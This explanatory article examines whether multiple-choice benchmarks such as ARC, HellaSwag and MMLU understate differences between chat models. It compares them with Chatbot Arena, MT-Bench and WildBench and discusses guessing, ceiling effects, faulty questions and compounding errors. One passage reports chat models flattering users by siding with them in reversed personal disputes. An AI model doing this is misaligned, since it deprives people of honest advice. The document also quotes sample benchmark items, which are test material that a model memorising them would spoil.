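# Why short-answer benchmarks such as ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU may understate differences between chat models

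## What the benchmarks ask and how chat models are compared

In research on language models, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the results, so that researchers can give different models the same test. ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, three of the best known, are multiple-choice. Each item has a few options, one of them correct, and a model's score is the percentage of items it gets right. They belong to a wider group of short-answer benchmarks, in which a model selects an option or produces a few words that a program can check. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes tests with fixed questions and known answers as the most common way to evaluate language models, partly because they are cheap and anyone can repeat them.

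People use chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude mostly for open-ended generation, which means writing a free response to a request that many different responses would satisfy. They ask for an explanation, a cover letter, a bedtime story or a working script. Short-answer benchmarks don't test this kind of writing, and a common complaint is that they make chat models look more alike than they are. Whether the complaint holds depends a good deal on how the benchmarks work, and on what they are compared with and how that works.

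### Three multiple-choice tests

The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) is the oldest of the three and is unrelated to ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI introduced it in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (2018). It contains 7,787 science questions that examiners wrote for schoolchildren aged about 8 to 13. Almost two thirds came from a single unnamed donor of exam material. Most questions have four options, though some have three or five, and the examiners also wrote the wrong options.

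Clark and colleagues wanted to push research past questions that a program can answer by matching words, so they ran two crude solvers over the whole collection. One sent the question plus each option to a search engine over a large web corpus and picked the option with the best-matching sentence. The other picked the option whose words appear near the question's words more often than chance would predict. The 2,590 questions that both solvers got wrong became the Challenge Set, and the remaining 5,197 became the Easy Set. A question about what a barometer measures went into the Easy Set because the web has many sentences about barometers and air pressure. The Challenge Set includes a question about which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it: luster, mass, weight or hardness. No sentence in the corpus states the answer, and "mineral" often appears near the wrong option,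 "hardness".

HellaSwag tests everyday common sense by giving the model the start of a short passage and asking it to pick the ending that really followed. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built it because BERT, a language model from Google, had soon scored over 86% on their earlier test, SWAG, where people scored 88%. BERT had largely learned to recognize the style of the wrong endings, which a weaker language model had written. When Zellers and colleagues deleted the start of each passage and trained BERT on the endings alone, it still picked the right one about 75% of the time.

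HellaSwag draws on 25,000 video captions and 45,000 passages from the how-to site WikiHow. OpenAI's first GPT model wrote many false endings for each, which then went through a procedure called adversarial filtering. A classifier trains on part of the data to tell true endings from machine-written ones. It then runs on the rest, and the false endings it spots easily are replaced with others from the pool. The data are split again at random, and the cycle repeats until the classifier's accuracy settles. Finally, crowd workers removed the false endings that a person would find realistic. The finished test has 70,000 items with four endings each. People scored 95.6% on it, and the best model of 2019 scored 47.3%. In one item, a bearded man talks to the camera and pulls faces. In the true ending he holds up a razor and starts to shave, while in one of the false endings he is eating on a ladder,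 still talking.

MMLU is broader and harder. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it to measure how much knowledge a model had picked up from its training text, across 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Students collected 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice papers for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. The test set contains 14,079 of these. Every question has four options, and the wrong ones come from the source material, as in ARC. One economics question is about what happens when the Federal Reserve buys bonds in the secondary market. The options are that the money supply grows, shrinks or stays the same, or that the discount rate changes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at roughly 90%, partly by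 guesswork. The largest GPT-3 model of the day scored 43.9%, while leading models now score close to the ceiling.

Hendrycks and colleagues knew of proposals to test free writing, but chose multiple-choice questions because generated text is notoriously hard to evaluate and has no standard metric.

### Base models and chat models

MMLU appeared two years before ChatGPT. GPT-3, the main model it tested, was a base model, meaning a language model trained only to predict text. Base models are good at continuing a document but unreliable at doing what a user asks. Developers turn a base model into a chat model, which follows instructions and holds a conversation, by training it further on example answers, on people's preferences between answers, or on rewards for good answers. This further training is called post-training.

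Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) show the difference with a small demonstration in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They gave an MMLU question about bonds to LLaMA-13B, a base model from Meta, and to Vicuna-13B, a chat model they had made by training LLaMA-13B on conversations, and told both to output only the answer. LLaMA wrote that the Federal Reserve buys bonds to increase the money supply, and Vicuna gave option A, which means the same thing. They then asked each model how this affects the user's daily life, with three examples. LLaMA's list repeated the growing money supply three times, while Vicuna wrote a few sentences each on interest rates, inflation and jobs.

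### One question, three ways of scoring it

A percentage score on ARC or MMLU can be calculated in quite different ways. All of them use the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The mineral question, with the options (A) luster, (B) mass, (C) weight and (D) hardness, can serve as an example.

In label scoring, the prompt contains the question and the four lettered options and ends with "Answer:". The evaluator compares the probabilities the model gives to the tokens A, B, C and D and takes the highest as its answer. If they are 0.50, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25, the model's answer is A, and it gets the point if A is correct. The remaining 0.10, which went to other tokens, and whatever the model would have written next do not affect the score. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-3 this way, and in most runs the prompt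 also included up to five solved examples from the same subject before the question.

Sequence scoring uses the text of the options in place of the letters. The evaluator puts "luster" after the question and computes how probable the model finds it there, then does the same for "mass", "weight" and "hardness", and takes the most probable. For an option of several tokens, the probabilities multiply, which in logarithms makes a sum:

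$$\log P(\text{option} \mid \text{question}) = \sum_{i} \log P(t_i \mid \text{question}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Here $t_1, t_2, \dots$ are the option's tokens. The method suits HellaSwag well because its options are continuations of a passage. It is also common. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), for example, takes its multiple-choice results from the LM Evaluation Harness, a popular open-source program that computes this log-likelihood for every option.

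Raw sequence scores are known to favor short options and common words. Each extra token lowers the sum, so evaluators often divide it by the option's length. Another variant corrects for common words by dividing the option's probability after the question by its probability when no question precedes it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives "weight" a probability of 0.03 after the mineral question and "luster" only 0.02, because "weight" is the more common word. If the probabilities without the question are 0.0001 for "weight" and 0.00001 for "luster", the question has made "weight" 300 times likelier and "luster" 2,000 times likelier. The corrected score therefore selects "luster", which is the right answer, even though the model and its knowledge of minerals have not changed.

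In generation scoring, the model writes a response, and a program extracts the answer to be graded. A chat model might explain that mass and weight require a scale and hardness a scratch test, and conclude that the answer is (A). A strict extraction rule accepts only a set formula such as "the answer is (A)", so it would give no credit to a response that ended "so it must be luster". A flexible rule accepts more phrasings but is more likely to pick up a letter the model mentioned in passing. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) used both kinds of rule on ARC's Challenge Set for models that reason in writing before they answer. Hendrycks and colleagues used a similar method earlier, in the MMLU paper, for UnifiedQA, a model that produced text. They took as its answer whichever option shared the most tokens with its output.

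Label and sequence scoring require access to a model's probabilities. Companies often withhold these for their commercial chat models, in which case generation scoring may be the only option. The procedures may give the same model different scores, and *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), by the developers of the LM Evaluation Harness, lists sensitivity to the evaluation set-up among the field's ongoing problems.

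### Instruments for free writing

Generation scoring still requires a known right answer. A travel essay has none, so a person or a model has to judge it. MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena and WildBench, which all rely on such judgments, come up repeatedly in the dispute over short-answer benchmarks.

MT-Bench is the smallest, with 80 questions. Zheng and colleagues wrote ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Each question has two turns, and the second builds on the first. In one, the model must write a blog post about a trip to Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. The usual grader is GPT-4, acting as an LLM judge, a language model that evaluates other models' responses. It can score a single answer or pick the better of two, and for mathematics it can be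 given a reference solution. Zheng and colleagues found that judges tend to favor whichever answer comes first, so the researchers run each comparison twice with the order swapped and count a win only when the same answer wins both times. Judges can also miss factual errors. In the bond example, GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's reply and called it accurate, even though the reply suggests that mortgage rates may rise when the Federal Reserve buys bonds, the reverse of the usual effect.

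Chatbot Arena ranks chat models by public vote. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and their partners started it in April 2023. A visitor types any prompt and gets replies from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor can then continue the conversation or vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the four voting options as "A is better", "B is better", "tie", and "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes that people cast after learning the names do not count toward the rankings.

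By January 2024, some 90,000 people had cast about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models, and 77% of the conversations were in English. The average reply in those data is 269 tokens long, while the average option in ARC's Challenge Set is 4.9 words long. The site has since become a company and has called itself Arena since January 2026. It now counts more than 82 million votes, including those for its image, video and web development leaderboards as well as text. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, to appear on the leaderboard.

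WildBench falls between the two, with real users' requests and a machine judge. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) built it from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. They dropped very short, very long, toxic and near-duplicate requests, and had three strong models rate the difficulty of the rest. They then removed tasks that all three rated easy. After a manual review, 1,024 tasks in 12 categories remained. In one task, a user asks for a beautiful and poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit's effect on the world economy, full of data and with ancient Indian historical references.

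Each task has its own checklist of five to ten questions, which Lin and colleagues drew up with the help of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus and then checked by hand. For the G20 essay the list includes whether the text exceeds 1,200 words and whether the Indian references are there. GPT-4-Turbo, as judge, works through the list before it gives a verdict, and the verdicts feed two measures:

- WB-Score is a mark from 1 to 10 for a single response. Lin and colleagues subtract 5, the mark for a borderline acceptable response, and double the result, so that a 7 becomes 4 and a 3 becomes −4.
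- WB-Reward compares the response with those of three baseline models of different strength: GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B Chat. Much better earns 1, slightly better 0.5, a tie 0, and the losses mirror the wins. A response slightly worse than the first baseline's, slightly better than the second's and much better than the third's averages out at 0.33.

Lin and colleagues also include an adjustable rule against padding. If the winning response is only slightly better and is longer than the losing one by more than a set number of characters, the comparison counts as a tie.

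### From votes to ratings

Arena's raw material is a long list of results of the form "this model beat that one". To make a leaderboard out of it, Chiang and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each model $m$ a single strength, $\xi_m$, and assumes that the chance of $m$ beating $m'$ depends only on the difference between their strengths:

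$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\xi_{m'} - \xi_m}}$$

If two models have equal strengths, each has a predicted probability of one half of winning a vote between them. The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. It gives less weight to each vote on a pair that the site showed often, so that frequent pairings do not dominate. The result is a preference rating, a score that sums up many votes on which of two responses is better.

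For display, the strengths go onto the scale of chess ratings. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, describe the step as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000, and call it purely cosmetic. On the chess scale the curve uses powers of 10, as Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, explained when they published the first leaderboard. With ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$ it reads

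$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

For a lead of 100 points, the exponent is −100/400 = −0.25. Since $10^{-0.25}$ is about 0.56, the expected win rate is 1/1.56, or about 64%. A 20-point lead gives 53%, and a 200-point lead gives 76%. Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, so 64% could mean 54% wins, 20% ties and 26% losses.

Until December 2023, Arena used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts both players' ratings after each game and gives recent games more weight. This suits people, whose skill changes over time. Most models don't change after release, so Arena now calculates ratings from all the votes at once, regardless of their order.

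Unlike benchmark scores, preference ratings are meaningful only relative to one another, because adding 50 points to every model's rating would not change any predicted win rate. Ratings also have no upper limit, whereas accuracy stops at 100%. Each model gets a single rating, so if A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the predicted rate at which A beats C is 76%, whatever the voters ask about.

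### How far two rankings agree

To say whether a benchmark and Arena agree, researchers usually compute a correlation. The ordinary kind, Pearson's, uses the scores themselves and is high when they fall near a straight line. Rank correlation uses only the order of the models. It runs from 1, for identical orders, through 0, for no relation, to −1, for one order that is the exact reverse of the other. Here are five imaginary models:

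| Model | Benchmark accuracy | Rank | Preference rating | Rank | Rank difference, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91% | 1 | 1310 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 90% | 2 | 1380 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 88% | 3 | 1290 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 86% | 4 | 1190 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 85% | 5 | 1240 | 4 | 1 |

The commonest version, Spearman's, takes the sum of the squared differences in rank, here 4, and the number of models $n$, here 5:

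$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8$$

The correlation is still high even though two pairs of neighbors have changed places. With so few models, though, one badly misplaced model can lower it sharply. If voters put A last and left the other four in the benchmark's order, the squared differences would add up to 20 and the correlation would be 0.

Rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences between models, so a benchmark can rank chat models nearly as people do and still understate those differences. If the five accuracies were 90.4%, 90.3%, 90.2%, 90.1% and 90.0%, the order and the correlation of 0.8 would be unchanged. Anyone reading the benchmark would think the models were equally good, yet voters prefer B to D about three times in four.

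## The case that short answers hide differences between chat models

The best-known version of this complaint comes from the 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues noticed that people much preferred chat models to the base models they were built from, but that the chat models did not always score correspondingly higher on benchmarks. They wrote that tests such as MMLU "cannot effectively tell the difference between these aligned models and the base models", using "aligned" to mean post-trained to fit what users want.

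They blamed the tasks in the usual tests, which in their view measure a model's core abilities on a narrow range of questions and leave out things that matter in a conversation, such as following instructions accurately over several turns. Their criticism also covers tests that aren't multiple choice. They grouped ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a programming test, because all five typically ask for a short, specific answer that a program can check.

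In the bond example, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B tied on the MMLU question and differed only on the follow-up about daily life, which an ordinary MMLU run doesn't include. But a single hand-picked exchange can't show how often this happens.

Others have since made the same case. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniBench*, describe a "format gap" between multiple-choice or short-answer tests and the questions people really ask. Their test grades answers to real users' questions on up to seven qualities, including completeness, practicality and insight. An MMLU score relates to only one of the seven, factuality. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) argues that multiple-choice questions reduce a model's writing ability to a single correct answer. Interconnects' *Evaluating and uncovering open LLMs*, an early blog post from inside the Hugging Face team that ran a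 leaderboard of classic benchmarks, makes a milder version of the case. It describes people who choose models as stuck between those benchmarks and chatbot rankings, when a business wants to know whether its customers complete their task.

### The scores from 2023

Zheng and colleagues backed their argument with scores for ten models. All ten are long obsolete, but eight share two base models, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, so the effect of post-training is easy to see. Alpaca is LLaMA trained on 52,000 short instruction-and-answer examples. Vicuna is LLaMA trained on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. The MT-Bench figure is the average score out of 10 that GPT-4 gave each model's answers.

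| Model | Post-training data | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| LLaMA-13B | none | 47.0 | 2.61 |
| Alpaca-7B | 4.4 million tokens | 40.1 | 4.54 |
| Alpaca-13B | 4.4 million tokens | 48.1 | 4.53 |
| Vicuna-7B, selected conversations | 4.8 million tokens | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B, first turns only | 184 million tokens | 44.1 | 6.04 |
| Vicuna-7B, all conversations | 370 million tokens | 47.1 | 6.00 |
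| Vicuna-13B, all conversations | 370 million tokens | 52.1 | 6.39 |

LLaMA-13B scores almost ten points higher on MMLU than the version of Vicuna-7B trained on about 3,000 selected conversations, but gets less than half of Vicuna's score on MT-Bench. However, LLaMA-13B is a base model, and few people would choose a base model as an assistant.

Alpaca-13B and the Vicuna-7B trained on all the conversations are a better pair for comparing chat models. They score almost the same on MMLU, at 48.1 for Alpaca and 47.1 for Vicuna, but on MT-Bench Vicuna leads by 6.00 to 4.53. Someone who saw only the MMLU scores would have had no reason to prefer Vicuna. The training data may be one cause, since the answers Alpaca learned from averaged 65 tokens, against 373 for Vicuna, so Vicuna had seen far more examples of full, developed answers. Such answers may be better, or they may merely suit the judge,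 GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues wrote that a small set of good conversations can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers.

The same table shows that the paper's claim about MMLU was too strong. LLaMA-7B rises from 35.2 to 47.1 after training on all the conversations, a gain of about 12 points. The gain is 9 points with first turns only and 2 points with the selected conversations, so MMLU scores do reflect post-training when there is a lot of it. The MT-Bench scores of the three versions of Vicuna-7B are within 0.09 of one another, even though their MMLU scores span ten points.

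The two tests partly agree. Their rank correlation is about 0.68 across all ten models, including GPT-3.5 (70.0 and 7.94) and GPT-4 (86.4 and 8.99), but only 0.38 among the eight LLaMA-based models. Zheng and colleagues concluded that no single benchmark can determine a model's quality and recommended using both kinds.

Four mechanisms could make chat models look more alike on a short-answer benchmark than they are in use. Researchers have observed two of them in real models: qualities that nobody scores, and scores that crowd together near the maximum. The effect of lucky guesses follows from arithmetic alone. The idea that small error rates add up over a long answer also rests on arithmetic, with some experimental support.

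### Qualities that nobody scores

In label scoring, the model writes nothing, and generation scoring counts only the final answer. A muddled explanation that ends in the right letter earns the same point as a clear one. Completeness doesn't affect the score, and following instructions matters only if the model gets the required format wrong. Since each item stands alone, the score also can't measure whether a model keeps track of what it wrote in earlier turns.

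Conversation brings out some differences between models. Zheng and colleagues found that human judges favored Claude and GPT-3.5 more strongly on the second turn of MT-Bench than on the first. But their results by category don't fit the idea that models differ most where answers are most open. GPT-3.5 led Vicuna-13B by 11 points in writing, where it won 50.9% of its comparisons and Vicuna-13B won 39.7%, and by 46 points in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong (63.8% to 18.0%).

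More recent evidence concerns advice. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through both the API, which other software uses to reach a model, and the ordinary chat website. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small and cheap model, scored 93.0% on MMLU through both.

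The prompts also included 100 personal disputes, each in two versions with the moral roles reversed. A model that sides with the user in both versions is telling people what they want to hear. Haiku avoided this in 72.6% of cases through the API and in only 44.2% on the website. That is a large difference for someone who wants honest advice, and the two MMLU scores don't reflect it. But the dispute test only counts which side the model takes, so a short-answer benchmark could measure this quality if it included suitable questions.

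A benchmark can omit a quality and still rank models correctly. MMLU would do so if the most knowledgeable models also always wrote the most clearly and helpfully. The argument that short answers hide differences therefore holds only if the scored and unscored qualities vary separately, as they apparently did for Alpaca and Vicuna. How often that happens depends on how developers train their models, which other groups have studied in fine-tuning experiments.

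### What guessing does to a gap

A model with no idea of the answer can still pick the right option. Leaderboards of multiple-choice tests sometimes show a random-guessing baseline for this reason, as the early Hugging Face one did according to Interconnects. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction $p$ of the questions and picks at random on the others. With $k$ options, its expected score is

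$$s = p + \frac{1-p}{k}$$

Random guessing narrows the gap between models on multiple-choice tests. On a four-option test, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 70% on average, because it gets a quarter of the remaining 40% right. A model that knows 40% scores 55%. The 20-point gap in knowledge becomes a 15-point gap in score. In general, guessing among $k$ options multiplies the gap by $1 - 1/k$, so the gap shrinks by a quarter on a four-option test and by half on a true-or-false test.

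An evaluator can reverse the calculation:

$$p = \frac{s - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

By this formula, LLaMA-7B's MMLU score of 35.2% corresponds to knowing 13.6% of the answers, and its score of 47.1% after post-training as Vicuna corresponds to 29.5%. The gain from post-training is therefore 16 points instead of 12.

Guessing is nevertheless a weak reason to distrust a ranking. On average, it doesn't change the order of two models or the ratio of their errors. In the first example, the models would get 40% and 60% of the questions wrong without guessing, and they get 30% and 45% wrong with it, so the weaker model makes one and a half times as many errors in both cases. Near the top of the scale, correcting for guessing makes little difference. Scores of 93.0% and 96.4% become 90.7% and 95.2%, which widens the gap by about one point.

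The formula also assumes that a model guesses evenly among the options when it can't work out the answer, which real models rarely do. If both models in the example could rule out two wrong options on every such question, they would score 80% and 70%, and half the gap would vanish. A weak model that picks tempting wrong options would do worse than chance, which would widen the gap. That is quite possible on ARC's Challenge Set and on HellaSwag, which both use material selected to defeat simple methods. The formula also ignores clues in the options, which can help a model beat chance without any knowledge of the subject.

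### Scores near the ceiling

A ceiling effect occurs when most models score so close to the maximum that their scores can differ only slightly. This is now the best-documented reason that ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU may understate differences between chat models. The figures below are API scores that Wang and colleagues collected between March and May 2026. AA-Omniscience, the last test, asks factual questions across many fields and offers no answer options.

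| Test | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Lowest of seven systems | Highest of seven systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 97.1% | 98.6% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| HellaSwag | 92.5% | 97.8% | 88.3% | 97.8% |
| MMLU | 93.0% | 96.4% | 93.0% | 96.4% |
| AA-Omniscience | 14.1% | 55.6% | 14.1% | 63.2% |

Anthropic's small model, Haiku, and its much larger model, Opus, are 3.4 points apart on MMLU and 41.5 points apart on AA-Omniscience. Wang and colleagues measured these gaps using 858 especially informative items to stand in for six benchmarks with 28,659 items in total, and 200 random questions from AA-Omniscience. The difference between the two gaps is still too large for sampling to explain.

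The wider spread on AA-Omniscience surely comes mainly from harder questions, not from open-ended generation. AA-Omniscience also asks for facts with known answers, and a grader marks each response right or wrong. Removing the answer options may contribute, but correcting for guessing widens the MMLU gap by only about a point. HellaSwag scores are less compressed than those on ARC and MMLU, with a range of 9.5 points. GPT-5.3 Instant scores lowest on HellaSwag but highest on ARC.

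Small gaps near the ceiling are also fragile, and a lead of a point or two on MMLU did not hold between the API and the website. When Wang and colleagues ranked the seven systems on MMLU both ways, the rank correlation was only 0.11. GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped from second place to sixth, and the faster setting of Gemini 3 Flash rose from sixth to second. On AA-Omniscience the correlation was 0.96. Part of the change in the MMLU rankings could reflect real differences, because the websites may not serve exactly the same model versions as the APIs.

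Developers seem to have already concluded that short-answer benchmarks may understate differences between chat models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 came out without a reported MMLU score, and that companies now favor harder tests. It cautions that a company may also leave out a score because of cost or marketing.

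Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how widespread the problem is. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the best score anyone has observed. Their index compares the gap between the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best $s_5$ with the uncertainty of that gap:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)}{\sqrt{n}} + \dfrac{s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}}$$

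Here $n$ is the number of questions. $S$ approaches 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and 0 when the gap is large. Of the 60 benchmarks they studied, 29 had $S$ of at least 0.7, which they class as high saturation.

The figure of 29 depends heavily on a choice in the formula. Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of $n$, rather than by $n$ as in ordinary sampling theory, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. The benchmarks keep much the same order under either choice, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of them stay in the same category. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth 90% on a test with 14,000 questions, roughly the size of MMLU. With the square root, $R$ is about 0.54 and the index is 0.75, so the test counts as highly saturated. With $n$ itself, $R$ is about 5.9 and the index is practically zero, so a two-point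 gap on MMLU is much larger than chance in the choice of questions would explain. Such gaps are doubtful for other reasons, such as differences in how the models are accessed or errors in the test.

Akhtar and colleagues compared 28 closed-ended benchmarks with 31 open-ended ones of similar age and found no meaningful difference in saturation, which complicates the case against short answers. They warn benchmark makers not to expect that switching from multiple choice to generated answers will keep a test useful for longer. However, their index suits scores that work like accuracy, and they say that judges' verdicts and preference ratings need different estimates of uncertainty, so the result is weak evidence about essays or advice.

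Human grading of free answers can also hit a ceiling, where it hardly distinguishes the best models. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, people graded open-ended responses in six domains against expert references. In one version of the analysis, all 28 pairings among the top-scoring models were equivalent to within 5 percentage points, while Claude and Gemini scored far lower, at 46.6% and 49.0%.

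### Faulty questions

Mistakes in the tests account for some of the ceiling on scores. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. From this sample, they estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty. The share was 57% in virology, mostly because of wrong official answers, and over 20% in college chemistry and logical fallacies. Some questions refer to an equation that is missing from the text. In one logic question, the formula marked correct differs from one marked wrong only by a pair of redundant brackets.

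If 6.49% of the questions are faulty, a perfectly informed model that missed all of them would score about 93.5%. If it picked the official answer to a quarter of them by luck, it would score about 95.1%. A model could score higher than either figure, because some unclear questions still have a sensible official answer and because models may have memorized the official answers. Gema and colleagues found models that did as well or better on the faulty questions in professional law and formal logic, and they suggest memorization as a possible reason. The highest scores are therefore hard to interpret, since a model could gain its last few points by reproducing errors.

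Faulty questions affect some models more than others. On virology, Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th with 57% on the full set of questions and tied for first with 93% on the sound ones. The leading score on the full set was only 60%, so a few points separated first place from sixteenth. Some of the other reported shifts can't be due to faulty questions alone. An older version of GPT-4 fell from 91% to 43% on human sexuality, which would require more than four fifths of the questions to be faulty. The original scores came from another group's run, and differences in how the two groups tested the models probably explain part of the change.

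HellaSwag has similar defects. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) describes items that contain grammatical errors, make no sense, or have several endings that fit. An error can make an item harder if it is in the correct ending, or give the answer away if it is in a wrong one. When several endings fit, a model may be marked wrong for a reasonable choice.

### Small errors in long answers

The last mechanism concerns what a small gap in accuracy would mean for longer work. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and another 97%. On a test of single steps they look almost equal. If the task has $n$ steps and every one must be right, the chance of success is $p^n$. Over 50 steps this gives

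$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.97^{50} \approx 0.22$$

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to ask how long a task a model can handle. The length at which the success rate falls to $s$ is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 97% accuracy, the number falls to about 23, so the two extra points triple the length of task the model can complete. Sinha and colleagues argue from this that short tests understate the value of improvements made when accuracy is already high, because each further gain looks trivial.

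The calculation assumes that the error rate stays constant, that one error doesn't affect the next, and that the model never corrects itself. To test what happens in practice, the researchers gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models, which ranged from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, were close to perfect on the first turn. Their results then diverged, and the larger models stayed accurate for clearly longer, but within 15 turns even the best model was getting fewer than half of its runs right.

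That is direct evidence that models can look equal on one step and differ widely over many. It also shows that the simple formula can overestimate how well models do over many steps. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the earlier turns, models made more mistakes later on, as if they were continuing the pattern. Models that reason in writing before they answer were largely unaffected, but they differed enormously in how many steps they could complete. When all the steps were in one turn, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432.

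Programming agents show a similar decline. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test with 100 chains of software bugs. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each repair started from correct code, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. The paper treats $p^n$ as a baseline for comparison rather than a description of how models behave. If an agent succeeds at each of four repairs 80% of the time, the baseline for all four is 41%. A real success rate of 10% would mean that something beyond the ordinary accumulation of errors had gone wrong.

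Other critics think the formula overstates the risk of error in ordinary writing. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a few key tokens carry most of the risk, that their number grows more slowly than the text, and that models often correct themselves midway. For example, a 100-token answer with five key tokens, each wrong 3% of the time, and no risk elsewhere would be right 86% of the time. An answer ten times as long would be right 74% of the time if it had only ten key tokens, but 22% of the time if it had 50, in proportion to its length.

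Nobody has shown that compounding errors separate chat models in everyday writing. Longer answers do tend to contain a larger share of false statements, but accumulated errors are only one of three explanations that *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) considers. Another is that a model uses up its most reliable facts early and has to rely on less reliable ones as the answer grows. One error in a running total also makes every later total wrong, whereas a reader can overlook one doubtful sentence in a travel guide and still find the rest useful. The compounding argument therefore fits long calculations and programs much better than it fits letters, stories or most advice.

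## The case that short-answer benchmarks rank chat models well enough

Defenders of short-answer benchmarks argue that models with high scores on tests like MMLU usually write well too, so these tests can replace ones that cost more to run.

Short-answer tests cost much less to run than human votes cost to collect. Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) estimate in *MixEval* that rating one model on Chatbot Arena costs about $2,936, or nearly 59,000 votes at an assumed five cents each. Their own short-answer test takes 6% of the time and cost of MMLU. Short-answer tests are also easy to repeat, and their results don't depend on anyone's taste, whereas a long or neatly formatted reply may sway a voter.

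### Benchmark scores and human ratings of Llama 2

In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) compared benchmark scores with human ratings for all four sizes of Meta's 2023 Llama 2 Chat models (7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters). All four were trained on 2 trillion tokens of text and went through the same kinds of post-training.

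For the human ratings, the researchers wrote prompts of the sort people send to chat models, such as a question about how to make minestrone soup and a request for a friendlier version of a note telling someone to stop parking in the writer's space. Other people held conversations of 3 to 15 turns with the models. Paid annotators then compared each Llama conversation with one from GPT-3.5 on a seven-point scale, where 1 meant a strong preference for Llama and 7 a strong preference for GPT-3.5. The 2,104 annotators judged 11,291 single-turn and 2,081 multi-turn samples. At least three people rated each comparison, which produced at least 40,000 ratings. Averaging these gave each model 55 human scores for different kinds of request.

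Each model also had 160 benchmark scores from ARC, HellaSwag, individual MMLU subjects, and many other tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and code. Schaeffer and colleagues correlated every benchmark score with every human score across the four models, which gave 8,800 correlations.

Most of the correlations with the human scores were strongly positive. HellaSwag, ARC and some MMLU subjects, including nutrition, sociology and public relations, had some of the highest average correlations. One of the best predictors was a task that tests whether a model follows an instruction that goes against its natural inclination, which is something users want. OpenBookQA, COPA and SIQA are also multiple-choice but had weak correlations or none, so the format alone didn't determine how well a test predicted the human scores.

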